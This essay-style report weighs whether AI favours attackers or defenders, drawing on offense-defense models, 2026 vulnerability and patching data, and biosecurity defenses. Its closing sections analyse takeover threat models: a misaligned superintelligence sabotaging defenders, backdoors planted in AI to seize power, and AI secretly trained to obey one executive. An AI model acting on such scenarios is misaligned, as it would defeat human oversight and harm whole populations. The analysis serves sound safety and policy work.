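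Defenders of d/acc would object to that path because it ends with a securing actor. Buterin prefers other ways of slowing things down. He thinks a treaty on the most advanced hardware may be the least intrusive, and he notes that much of the technology for securing computers would also help countries verify such a treaty. He warns that military developers will try to exempt themselves, which could leave the most dangerous work free to continue. EconoTimes reports his idea for a "transparent sandbox," which would physically split a model's trained parameters among several jurisdictions so that no single organization could easily control the whole model.

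A final arrangement with an enforcer is not a distributed exit, because the distributed order was only a transition to it. Without an enforcer, the arrangement faces the same objections about hidden attacks and growing numbers. A treaty among several states falls between these cases, depending on whether any one body can compel the rest.

A bridge also works best while the strongest AI has few owners. Five governments that wanted to inspect one another would need arrangements between 10 pairs, while fifty would need 1,225. Plans that spread the strongest AI widely therefore make a later agreement harder to reach. Buterin favors spreading technology, but he recognizes part of this problem and doesn't think speeding up the most advanced AI is good just because someone does it openly.

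A defender who wants to keep a treaty possible has reason to share vaccine designs and security tools freely but release frontier models much more slowly. But if the public gets only older models, a few laboratories and governments keep the strongest ones, and everyone else has to trust them to give up that advantage later.

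## What decides whether defense can keep up with attack?

The case for wide access depends on defenders gaining more from AI than attackers do. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasions and cyberattacks (*How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, 2019), growing investment by both sides favors attackers at first and defenders later.

### Filling the gaps

An army with few troops can't defend its whole border, so an invader can mass at a weak point. If both armies grow, the invader at first gets more soldiers through. But a border has a limited length, and only so many soldiers can fight in one place. Once the defender has enough troops to hold every point, the invader has no gap to use. In 1940, Germany went around the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications that France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defense would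 plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

Software flaws follow a similar pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds a share x of them. Attackers find 100·x flaws, and defenders miss a share 1 − x of those, so 100·x·(1 − x) stay exploitable. The last column of the table shows what happens if defenders leave a fifth of the flaws they find unpatched.

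| Share each side finds | Exploitable flaws, all finds patched | Exploitable flaws, a fifth unpatched |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 |

If AI raised the share of flaws each side finds from 10 to 50 percent, the number of exploitable flaws would nearly triple, even though defenders would find five times as many. An attacker may also need only one flaw. Even with perfect patching, each side would have to find 99 percent of the flaws before the expected number of exploitable ones fell to about one. If a fifth of the flaws defenders find go unpatched, about 20 of the 100 remain exploitable when both sides find everything, and better discovery can't reduce that number further.

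The formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both used the same AI and found the same 50 flaws, defenders could patch everything the attackers knew about, so Garfinkel and Dafoe expect such overlap to favor defense. The formula also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers keep writing new code, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them.

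### When defenders can't cover everything

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, but it achieves something if it gets through anywhere.

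Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and interceptors hit 80 percent of the time. Two missiles out of 10 would get through, and 20 out of 100, so the ship is worse off when both sides fire more. The ship also can't fill the sky with interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. Swarms of defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover together and each might stop several attackers.

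Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. But the second condition helps explain why air filters are more appealing than a separate vaccine for each virus, since a country has far fewer buildings than there are possible viruses.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models attackers as gathering around a flaw for as long as it stays open. Defenders first have to find the flaw, which then joins a queue for patching. The average number of successful attacks per flaw stays finite only if the group of attackers grows more slowly than both the defenders' discovery rate and their spare patching capacity. A team that can patch 10 flaws a week while 8 new ones arrive has a spare capacity of 2 a week.

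Above the threshold, a few flaws that stay open unusually long attract so many attackers that the average damage becomes infinite in the model. Real attackers would run out of victims, and the average stays finite in a second version of the model, where attackers lose interest over time. The threshold is best read as a warning that damage can rise suddenly.

Cosandal and colleagues also find that the same proportional improvement on both sides can push a safe system over the threshold. If AI sped up every step equally, the same events would happen sooner, but it may speed up only some steps. Suppose each active attacker attracts new ones at a rate of 3 a week and attackers leave at a rate of 2, for net growth of 1, while defenders discover flaws at a rate of 1.5. If AI doubles recruitment and discovery but attackers leave no faster, net growth rises to 4, which is above the new discovery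 rate of 3.

### Does the balance rarely change?

Some optimists expect AI to have little effect on the balance between offense and defense, because that balance has rarely changed before. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not overrun the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Death rates in war swung widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to aircraft. This may be because every attacker also has something to defend. Invaders have to hold the land they take, and hackers need secure computers of their own.

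War deaths and cybercrime figures are weaker evidence about the balance between attack and defense than they seem. War deaths depend heavily on how much nations will sacrifice before they give up. The First World War, for example, killed millions even though trenches gave defenders a great advantage. Cybercrime figures are misleading because people moved banking and shopping online only once encryption had made it reasonably safe. Better encryption was a large shift toward defense, but it led to a bigger internet rather than fewer attacks.

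A stable long-run average also doesn't rule out large temporary swings. The death rate in war has varied by roughly a factor of 100. If a new weapon killed everyone during one such swing, the balance between attack and defense could not recover. No historical record could include such a case, because there would be no survivors to write it.

Human wars are an even weaker guide to an attacker that doesn't need a livable world. Conquerors usually want land, cities and workers. A misaligned AI with automated factories and power stations might want none of these, so it could use weapons that ruin the planet for people. It would have a reason to hold back only while it still needed people to repair its power lines. The theory of offense and defense still applies to such an AI, because it would have to get past the guards and security systems around a nuclear arsenal before it could use the weapons.

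The historical record puts some burden of proof on people who predict that defense will collapse. They should be able to describe the attack that would cause the collapse and explain why defenders couldn't adapt in time.

### Can strong domains make up for weak ones?

Under the single-domain argument, other defenses don't help if one weakness is enough for takeover. But Vitalik Buterin has argued in an interview that domains that favor defenders can compensate for domains that favor attackers. Cannons defeated castles, for example, but he thinks it's unclear whether warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. One reader objected that secure computers don't compensate for easy biological attacks, and that nuclear weapons have made physical warfare heavily favor attackers.

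Strong defense in one domain can make up for weak defense in another only if an attacker has to win in both. Suppose a terrorist group has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a laboratory's computers and, independently, a 50 percent chance of spreading a virus. If it has to do both, it succeeds 5 percent of the time, and perfect computer security would stop it completely. If either attack alone would be catastrophic, the chance that at least one works is 55 percent, and perfect computer security would cut that only to 50 percent.

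Buterin's example of castles comes from wars in which defeat was rarely final. A lord who lost a castle could find allies, fight in the open or build thicker walls. Buterin's claim holds for such wars and for attacks with several necessary steps, but it fails for any single attack that could end civilization. Defenders should therefore look for steps that an attacker can't skip. For example, an AI without robots would have to persuade or pay people to do its laboratory work, which would give suppliers and colleagues a chance to notice.

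### Law and speed

Obeying the law slows defenders even in routine work. A security company that discovers a flaw in a hospital's network generally can't install a fix without the hospital's permission, while attackers break in without asking. Legislators could give defensive AIs more freedom, but an AI with a legal right to enter other people's computers would itself be dangerous.

Defenders also need tools they can trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a lack of standard quality checks makes AI tools hard to adopt in critical sectors, a problem attackers don't have. A criminal can use a program that fails nine times in ten, but a hospital can't risk using security software that might shut off its ventilators.

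Defense can fall behind if defenders are slow to adopt AI. In an example from *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), AI quadruples the rates of new vulnerabilities and of attacks, and the expected number of open vulnerabilities rises substantially if defenders don't use AI as well. Governments can influence the balance between attack and defense, because it depends partly on research funding, deployment standards and decisions about who gets access to which models.

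### Who gets the strongest AI first

A head start could outweigh these handicaps. In the example with 100 flaws and perfect patching, suppose a new AI finds 90 percent of the flaws and an old one finds half. If defenders have the new AI and attackers the old one, 5 flaws stay exploitable, compared with 45 if the positions are reversed.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the biggest developers tend to get new capabilities first. As chips and algorithms improve, reaching any level of performance becomes cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements let the biggest spenders reach new levels of performance. Dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first in a few expensive models, and the leaders can build defenses before those capabilities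 spread.

A better model does not always provide a better defense. If a terrorist's AI can already design a deadly virus, the terrorist may not care that a company has a far better AI. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favor attackers this strongly, and they want governments to prepare ways to restrict such capabilities before they spread.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when the leading models gain a capability and when it becomes widely available. She thinks governments can't keep a fixed capability scarce forever, because it keeps getting cheaper. If nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

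Toner would rather lengthen the buffer and use it to prepare. Developers can delay open releases by months or years and test for dangerous abilities early to give everyone more warning. Meanwhile, governments and companies can secure power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends reducing the harm a capability does at a given level of spread, since controlling the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows.

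This approach suits a distributed exit because thousands of organizations can do the work without anyone in overall command. But it depends on a few developers having the best models before everyone else, so it conflicts with plans to release those models to everyone at once.

The buffer may also be too short. Toner acknowledges that a new technique could suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking, or that several threats could arrive together. She limits her argument to human misuse and is less hopeful about AI takeover. If the leading model were misaligned, the attacker would have the head start.

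### Preventing attacks or detecting them

Defenders who get good AI in time still have to decide how to use it. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model financial institutions whose AI agents all run on the same underlying model. The institutions can use defensive AI for prevention, which means removing a dangerous ability such as an agent's permission to make large payments, or for detection, which means watching for suspicious behavior. They find that defensive AI reduces irreversible losses across the whole system only when institutions use it for prevention.

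Better detection can increase irreversible losses. In the model, an attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between detectable attacks and irreversible ones that monitors can't catch. If both are equally rewarding at first, the attacker splits the effort evenly. If better monitoring then halves the reward from detectable attacks, the attacker puts 80 percent of the effort into irreversible ones under one plausible setting of the model. Total harm falls by about a fifth, but irreversible harm rises by about a quarter.

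Prevention also lasts longer than monitoring, which has to improve whenever attackers do. A permission that a bank has removed, for example, stays removed. However, Nagaraj and Lee find that institutions left to themselves spend too little on prevention, because each ignores the losses it would pass on to others. Voluntary coordination wouldn't help, since each institution's best choice is the same whatever the others do. A legal minimum for prevention would help, and national regulators could set one without a world authority.

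These conclusions rest on illustrative numbers and on the assumption that nobody can intercept an irreversible act. A bank that held large payments for an hour, for example, would give its monitors a chance to stop one. The model also keeps the attacker's effort fixed, whereas in practice detection sometimes leads to arrests. The model still gives some support to Buterin's preference for protecting targets over hunting attackers.

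This kind of prevention is harder in biology. A bank can cancel an agent's access to its payment system, but nobody can withdraw knowledge about viruses once it has been published. Air filters may be the closest equivalent, because they can slow an outbreak before anyone has detected it.

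## What do cybersecurity and biology show so far?

Cybersecurity provides the best evidence so far on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, because several organizations count how many software flaws researchers find, developers fix and attackers exploit. Biology has no comparable record, so the evidence there comes mainly from companies' safety tests, past outbreaks and trials of particular defenses.

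### Finding flaws

AI has become much better at finding software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026.

The public catalog of software flaws (CVEs) has grown just as fast. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that it gained more than 100,000 entries between January and mid-November, over twice as many as in all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI.

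Microsoft's monthly security releases show the same surge. Before June 2026 they covered about 100 flaws on average. The October release covered 1,415, according to figures from Cisco's security research group, Talos, reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) notes that this is more than Microsoft fixed in any earlier full year.

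The CVE catalog somewhat overstates the change. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* explains that GitHub and VulnCheck had been adding old records, and that there is more software than before. Still, the June forecast of 66,000 turned out to be far too low.

Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. That would support Vitalik Buterin's optimism about software, although nobody yet knows how many flaws new code will contain.

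### Fixing them

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, to find flaws in critical software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, reports some of the flaws to the projects' maintainers, and lists them in a public ledger.

By November 2, Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them in the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity sorted the listed findings by status.

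| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Anthropic had marked only about 4 percent of findings as fixed, excluding duplicates and withdrawn ones. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the number of fixes rose by 15 between early September and early November, while the ledger grew by 4,613 entries. At that pace, maintainers would need about 50 years to fix the flaws already reported to them.

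The true pace is probably faster, because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and its dashboard shows more fixes. Cornelißen (2026) compared the two in *Glasswing* and found that maintainers had released patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them (about 12 percent), whether or not they had replied to the reports.

The ledger also leaves out flaws that companies find and fix in their own products, where progress seems to be much faster. Anthropic wrote in a May 2026 update that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports similar work on Anthropic's own systems. These are the companies' own accounts. Anthropic and VulnCheck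 also have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells the model and VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

Large companies and open-source projects differ mainly in staff. Oracle can assign engineers to a sudden surge of reports, whereas a program that thousands of businesses rely on may be maintained by a few volunteers. In October, Anthropic said it had found over 29,000 candidate flaws but had managed to review only about 6,000 by hand.

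Maintainers have limited time to review reports, and bad ones use it up too. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he examined, he judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. This is only one project, but Cornelißen points to a broader problem with severity ratings. In an analysis VulnCheck cites, Claude rated 91.5 percent of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

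Outside security firms checked only 6,376 of Anthropic's findings. Anthropic says 94.2 percent of those are genuine, but it counts duplicates as genuine. Cornelißen's much smaller scanning project checks every finding and attaches evidence before reporting it. Developers have fixed 80 percent of its 120 findings. Those findings came from just 15 projects, so the two efforts aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that careful checking can matter more than the number of flaws an AI finds.

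These results fit the example in which attackers and defenders search a program with 100 flaws. In that example, leaving a fifth of the discovered flaws unpatched canceled much of the benefit of better discovery. The unpatched share in Anthropic's open-source work is much larger so far.

### How long can a flaw stay secret?

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the developer privately and wait before publishing it. This protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old 90-day wait assumed others were unlikely to find the same flaw independently. From January 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, because AI has made such rediscovery more common.

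Suppose the chance that someone else finds a particular flaw is 2 percent a month. The chance that they find it within three months is then about 6 percent. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20 percent, the three-month chance rises to about 49 percent, so the flaw is about as likely to be found in that time as to stay secret.

A shorter wait before publishing a flaw puts pressure on developers to fix it quickly, but the flaw may become public before the fix is ready. If a maintainer needs 60 days to write a fix, a 30-day wait could expose users for a month, while a 90-day wait keeps the flaw private until the fix is ready. Anthropic says it will agree on a separate timeline for flaws that take longer to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure.

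Rediscovery by another defender is good for users, though embarrassing for Anthropic. Duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to over 1,600 in November, and Garrity warns that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix it first.

CVE counts also suggest that defense does not depend on one company. VulnCheck attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total. Many other researchers and companies found the rest, using a range of tools. However, the strongest models still come from a few developers, who decide which defenders can use them first.

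### Removing whole classes of flaws

Defenders can avoid some of this backlog by giving attackers less to attack. A server without a remote printing feature, for example, can't have a flaw in that feature, though someone may need it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* that in October 2026, Claude flagged 493 places in 25 open-source projects where developers could reduce what there is to attack.

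In formal verification, engineers state a property precisely, such as "this program never reads memory it shouldn't," and write a mathematical proof that the code has it. A computer then checks every step of the proof. The proof covers every input within its stated limits, while testing can only show that the program behaved well on the inputs someone tried.

The labor required has held back formal verification. A team needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, a small operating system kernel. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes how Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after first fixing bugs. This is the best evidence yet for Buterin's hope that AI could make important software secure instead of just patching it faster.

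The proofs rule out only some failures in those libraries. One proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, a stolen password or a fault in the chip. The 123 libraries are also a small part of the software that a hospital or a power company runs.

### What attackers do with the flaws

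Attackers exploit only a small share of cataloged flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) divides the number of newly exploited flaws by the number newly published. This ratio falls from 2.7 percent in late 2023 to 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026. In *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), it is still about 1.4 percent in November.

A steady percentage can be misleading. If attackers exploit 1.4 percent of flaws, they exploit 700 when there are 50,000 and 1,400 when there are 100,000. Three groups have measured how fast exploitation is growing. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports the figures from Google's threat researchers.

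| Source of the count | Period | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck (Garrity) | First half of 2026, compared with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Cisco Talos (Hinton) | October 2026, compared with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google (Greig) | January to August 2026 | Monthly total doubled | 141, compared with 127 in all of 2025 |

Google's count averages about 18 exploited flaws a month, up from 11 in 2025. The three groups use different lists and periods, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But exploitation is rising in all three counts, and it is rising much more slowly than discovery in the VulnCheck and Talos figures.

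Attackers have exploited AI-found software flaws at close to the rate for all flaws. Garrity matched 1,061 AI-found flaws against records of real attacks and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3 percent. Most flaws can't be exploited reliably and don't give access to anything valuable, so attackers have little use for them.

Attackers are getting faster, though by how much depends on the measure. In Garrity's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, but the number of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

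A security patch can also help attackers. They can compare the program before and after the patch to find the flaw, then break into computers whose owners haven't installed it. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to automate this comparison because it is easier than finding new flaws.

Defenders who find a software flaw first can lose that advantage within days of its disclosure. In a case from early 2026, an AI research agent discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups followed within the week. Finding the flaw first didn't help customers who updated too late.

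Organizations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to the ratings firm Moody's, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October. Releasing patches faster does little for organizations that install them this late, and may even show attackers more flaws to exploit.

### Which way does cybersecurity lean?

So far, AI has helped defenders more than attackers in finding security flaws, and attacks have not increased as much as discoveries. Garrity reaches a similar conclusion but warns that it is too early to be sure, because attackers often exploit flaws months or years after they are published. The defenders' advantage is clearest for products whose makers employ large security teams and install updates automatically, and weakest for volunteer projects, old industrial equipment and organizations that update slowly.

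None of these counts measures harm. A flaw in a little-used website plugin and a flaw that lets someone shut down a power grid each count as one. Spies try to stay hidden, so the most serious intrusions may be missing from the lists of exploited flaws. No hacker has caused a global catastrophe, so a low rate of ordinary attacks is weak evidence about how likely one is.

The counts also come from a period when defenders had a head start. Anthropic limited access to Mythos, so in the first months of Glasswing, selected defenders had a stronger model than most attackers. Plans for wide access would give everyone the strongest model on the same day, and those months didn't test that.

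### Evidence on biological attack

For biology, the most direct evidence comes from tests of AI models before release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Being unable to rule out that a model is dangerous doesn't show that it is. A model may answer difficult biology questions without being able to teach a beginner the practical skills that laboratory work requires. But waiting for clearer evidence is risky, because that evidence might be an attack. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, while waiting may leave people unprotected.

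Biology may also favor attackers for reasons that don't depend on AI. A contagious pathogen copies itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver every mask, test and dose of vaccine. Nobody can update human immune systems the way a software company can patch millions of computers overnight. An attacker who doesn't care who gets infected also doesn't need to control where the disease spreads.

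Covid shows how large the gap in speed can be. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine almost 11 months later. That was far faster than for any earlier vaccine, but well over a million people had died by then.

### Defenses that work before anyone identifies the disease

Ventilation and filters can remove germs from the air without anyone knowing which germs are there. Engineers measure ventilation in air changes per hour. If an infected person breathes out germs at a steady rate, the concentration of germs in the room is roughly inversely proportional to the number of air changes per hour. If a room has three air changes per hour and filters add the equivalent of six more, the air will hold about a third as many germs.

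Far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that kills germs but barely penetrates skin, might do much better. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, Eadie and colleagues (2022) released bacteria into a test room with three air changes an hour. Five lamps cut airborne bacteria by about 98 percent, equivalent to another 184 air changes an hour. The lamps also produce some ozone, and researchers have less evidence on the safety of decades of exposure than on short-term safety.

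Test-room results don't show how much disease the lamps would prevent. People also infect one another at close range, where germs may pass between them before a lamp or filter can act, and in places that have neither. Suppose each infected person infects three others, and clean air prevents 80 percent of infections in the buildings that have it. If half of all infections would otherwise happen in those buildings, each person would still infect 1.8 others, and the outbreak would grow. At 90 percent, each would infect 0.84 others, and the outbreak would die out.

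Cleaning the air in only some buildings still slows the disease and protects the people inside, so a school or city can benefit without waiting for anyone else. This makes clean air a good fit for a distributed exit. But few places are close to the coverage needed to stop an outbreak. Putting one $200 filter in each of 100 million homes would cost $20 billion, before electricity and replacement parts, and most homes have more than one room to filter.

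Respirators are the cheapest backup. A reusable rubber one costs roughly $30, lasts for years and, with good filters and a tight fit, removes nearly all particles from the air its wearer breathes. Equipping the 50 million people who keep food, water, power and hospitals running would cost about $1.5 billion. These workers would need to own the respirators before an outbreak, since factories can't meet a sudden worldwide demand. They would also need a warning so they know when to put them on.

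### Warning and response

Metagenomic monitoring could give that warning. It reads whatever genetic material is in a sample of sewage or nasal swabs, so unlike a PCR test it can pick up an unfamiliar virus.

How early sewage sequencing detects a new virus depends largely on how many genetic fragments a laboratory reads. Suppose that when 1 percent of a city's residents are infected, one in every 10 million fragments in its sewage comes from the virus. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments would find about 100 from the virus. When only 0.01 percent of residents are infected, it would find about one, which is too few to rely on. If infections double every five days, going from 0.01 to 1 percent takes about 33 days, so reading more fragments could reveal the virus up to a month earlier. Analysts would also have to recognize the virus as dangerous, and officials would have to act.

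The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If cases doubled every five days, they would double 20 times in that period, turning one case into about a million. If masks and clean air stretched the doubling time to 20 days, cases would double only five times, and one case would become 32. Fast vaccines therefore work best alongside defenses that slow the disease from the start.

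Governments sometimes stop supporting even proven defenses. Developers can adapt mRNA vaccines quickly, but in August 2025 the US health department wound down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA can check each order for dangerous sequences and each customer for a legitimate purpose. Unlike an air filter, screening protects people only by stopping an attacker. It can fail if a few suppliers refuse, since a dangerous customer needs only one of them. The members of one industry group have agreed to screen, and the group estimates that they account for about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity for making genes.

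Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that AI could redesign proteins of concern so that biosecurity screening software often missed them. The researchers worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing. The updated programs caught an average of 97 percent of the redesigned sequences most likely to still work. The study is encouraging because defenders found the gap first and competing suppliers fixed it together, but the remaining 3 percent shows that screening can't be the only defense.

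Laws could close the gap left by suppliers that don't screen orders, but only if nearly every country that makes DNA passes and enforces them. In the United States, a 2024 policy required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace that policy.

### Which way does biology lean?

| Defense | Readiness | Rough cost | Use so far |
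|---|---|---|---|
| Air filtration | Mature | $100 to $300 for a small room | Common in hospitals, uneven elsewhere |
| Far-UVC light | Works in test rooms; long-term studies continue | Hundreds of dollars or more per lamp | Rare |
| Reusable respirators | Mature | About $30 each | Common in industry, rare in homes |
| Metagenomic monitoring | Works in pilot programs | Mainly sequencing and staff | A small number of sites |
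| Fast vaccines | Proven at 11 months; 100 days is a goal | Billions of dollars for a worldwide campaign | Depends on factories and funding between outbreaks |
| DNA order screening | Mature for known threats | Small compared with the price of an order | Most large suppliers, often voluntarily |

Biology currently tends to favor attackers, as *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* also concludes. But filters and respirators already work against a wide range of airborne diseases, and much of the attackers' advantage exists because such defenses aren't deployed widely enough.

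AI speeds up biological defense less than it speeds up cybersecurity. It can help design a vaccine or recognize an unfamiliar sequence, but someone still has to run clinical trials, build factories and fit equipment in millions of buildings. If AI made biological attacks much easier within two or three years, a fifteen-year program to equip buildings would come too late for most people, but stockpiles of respirators could be ready in time.

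### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is thinner and doesn't clearly favor either side. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can be as persuasive as content written by people. The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

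People in that experiment had agreed to talk with the chatbot, but propagandists target people without their consent. Defensive tools such as Community Notes and Taiwan's Message Checker are easy to copy, but they help only people who use them or read platforms that use them. They also haven't been tested against an AI much more persuasive than any human.

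## Would power stay spread out as AI speeds up its own development?

Defenders got their head start in Project Glasswing because Anthropic chose to share Mythos with them. Defenders would be much worse off if the leading company kept its best AI to itself and pulled far ahead of everyone else. That could happen in an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities grow far faster than before.

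### How a lead of a few months grows

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years, and that people can use ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeably. But she argues that if AI enormously accelerated research, systems a few months apart would differ greatly in ability.

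If capability doubles every D months and a follower is L months behind, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable. The table gives this factor for several cases.

| Capability doubles every | 1 month behind | 3 months behind | 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 2 weeks | 4.5 | 90 | About 8,200 |

Capability has no natural unit, so a factor of 90 doesn't mean 90 times as much power. One usable measure is the length of the tasks an AI can complete, which the research organization METR tracks by how long they take a person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits METR's data and finds that the best open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. By the formula, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. That is a modest advantage, and Mozilla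 thinks either kind of model will do for jobs under eight hours.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Vitalik Buterin compared patterns of growth. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, a company that is twice as capable as its rival stays twice as capable. If growth is faster than exponential, leads widen. For example, if each AI's growth rate rises in proportion to its capability and the leader starts 10 percent ahead, the leader is 1.8 times as capable as the follower by the time the follower has improved fivefold. When the follower has improved tenfold, the leader is 11 times as capable.

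Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, in which someone finds an algorithm that improves AI as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power would, uses it immediately, and then finds all the other improvements before anyone else. He doubts that rivals' capabilities would stay close if that happened.

Even in the fastest row of the table, a follower three months behind still reaches every level three months after the leader. If the easy improvements ran out after half a year, the follower would catch up three months later. The leader's advantage could therefore be enormous but brief, so it matters what the leader could do with it in that time.

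### Could the leader turn its advantage into control?

Some strategists think whoever leads in AI could take control of the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls this view the dominance doctrine and breaks it into steps. First, AI takes over most AI research, so human experts no longer limit its speed. Shortages of chips and energy might still slow the research, but AI could help design and produce better chips. The leader's advantage then grows until nobody can catch up. Next, the leader's AI develops new weapons, such as coordinated drone swarms or missile defenses strong enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. Finally, the leader uses threats or force to shut down every other AI program.

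Cotra's argument requires only a constant gap in time, but the doctrine's first step is that followers fall further and further behind. The doctrine also assumes that the people who build a superintelligence can control it. Even if they can, the winning country might not remain stable, because an engineer could hide a backdoor in the AI and use it to seize power from the government.

Cotra similarly worries that the police and the army could come to depend on one company's AI, which the company had secretly trained to obey its chief executive rather than the government. A reader of her essay thought it more likely that governments would take over the companies first, which would concentrate power in governments instead.

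Daniel Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson disagree about the second step, from better AI to better weapons. Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose, because it might think of an attack they had not considered or find a way to sabotage their preparations. Davidson replied that rolling out physical infrastructure takes years even with AI, so a defender who is six months late should still have time.

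Their answers fit different kinds of attack. The formula for AI capability also works for factories. A six-month lead gives the leader only 1.4 times as many weapons as its rival if weapons factories double their output every year, but 64 times as many if they double it every month. An AI that discovers how to disable a rival's computers needs no factories and could attack the same day. Davidson's point is therefore strong for drones and missile shields and much weaker for hacking.

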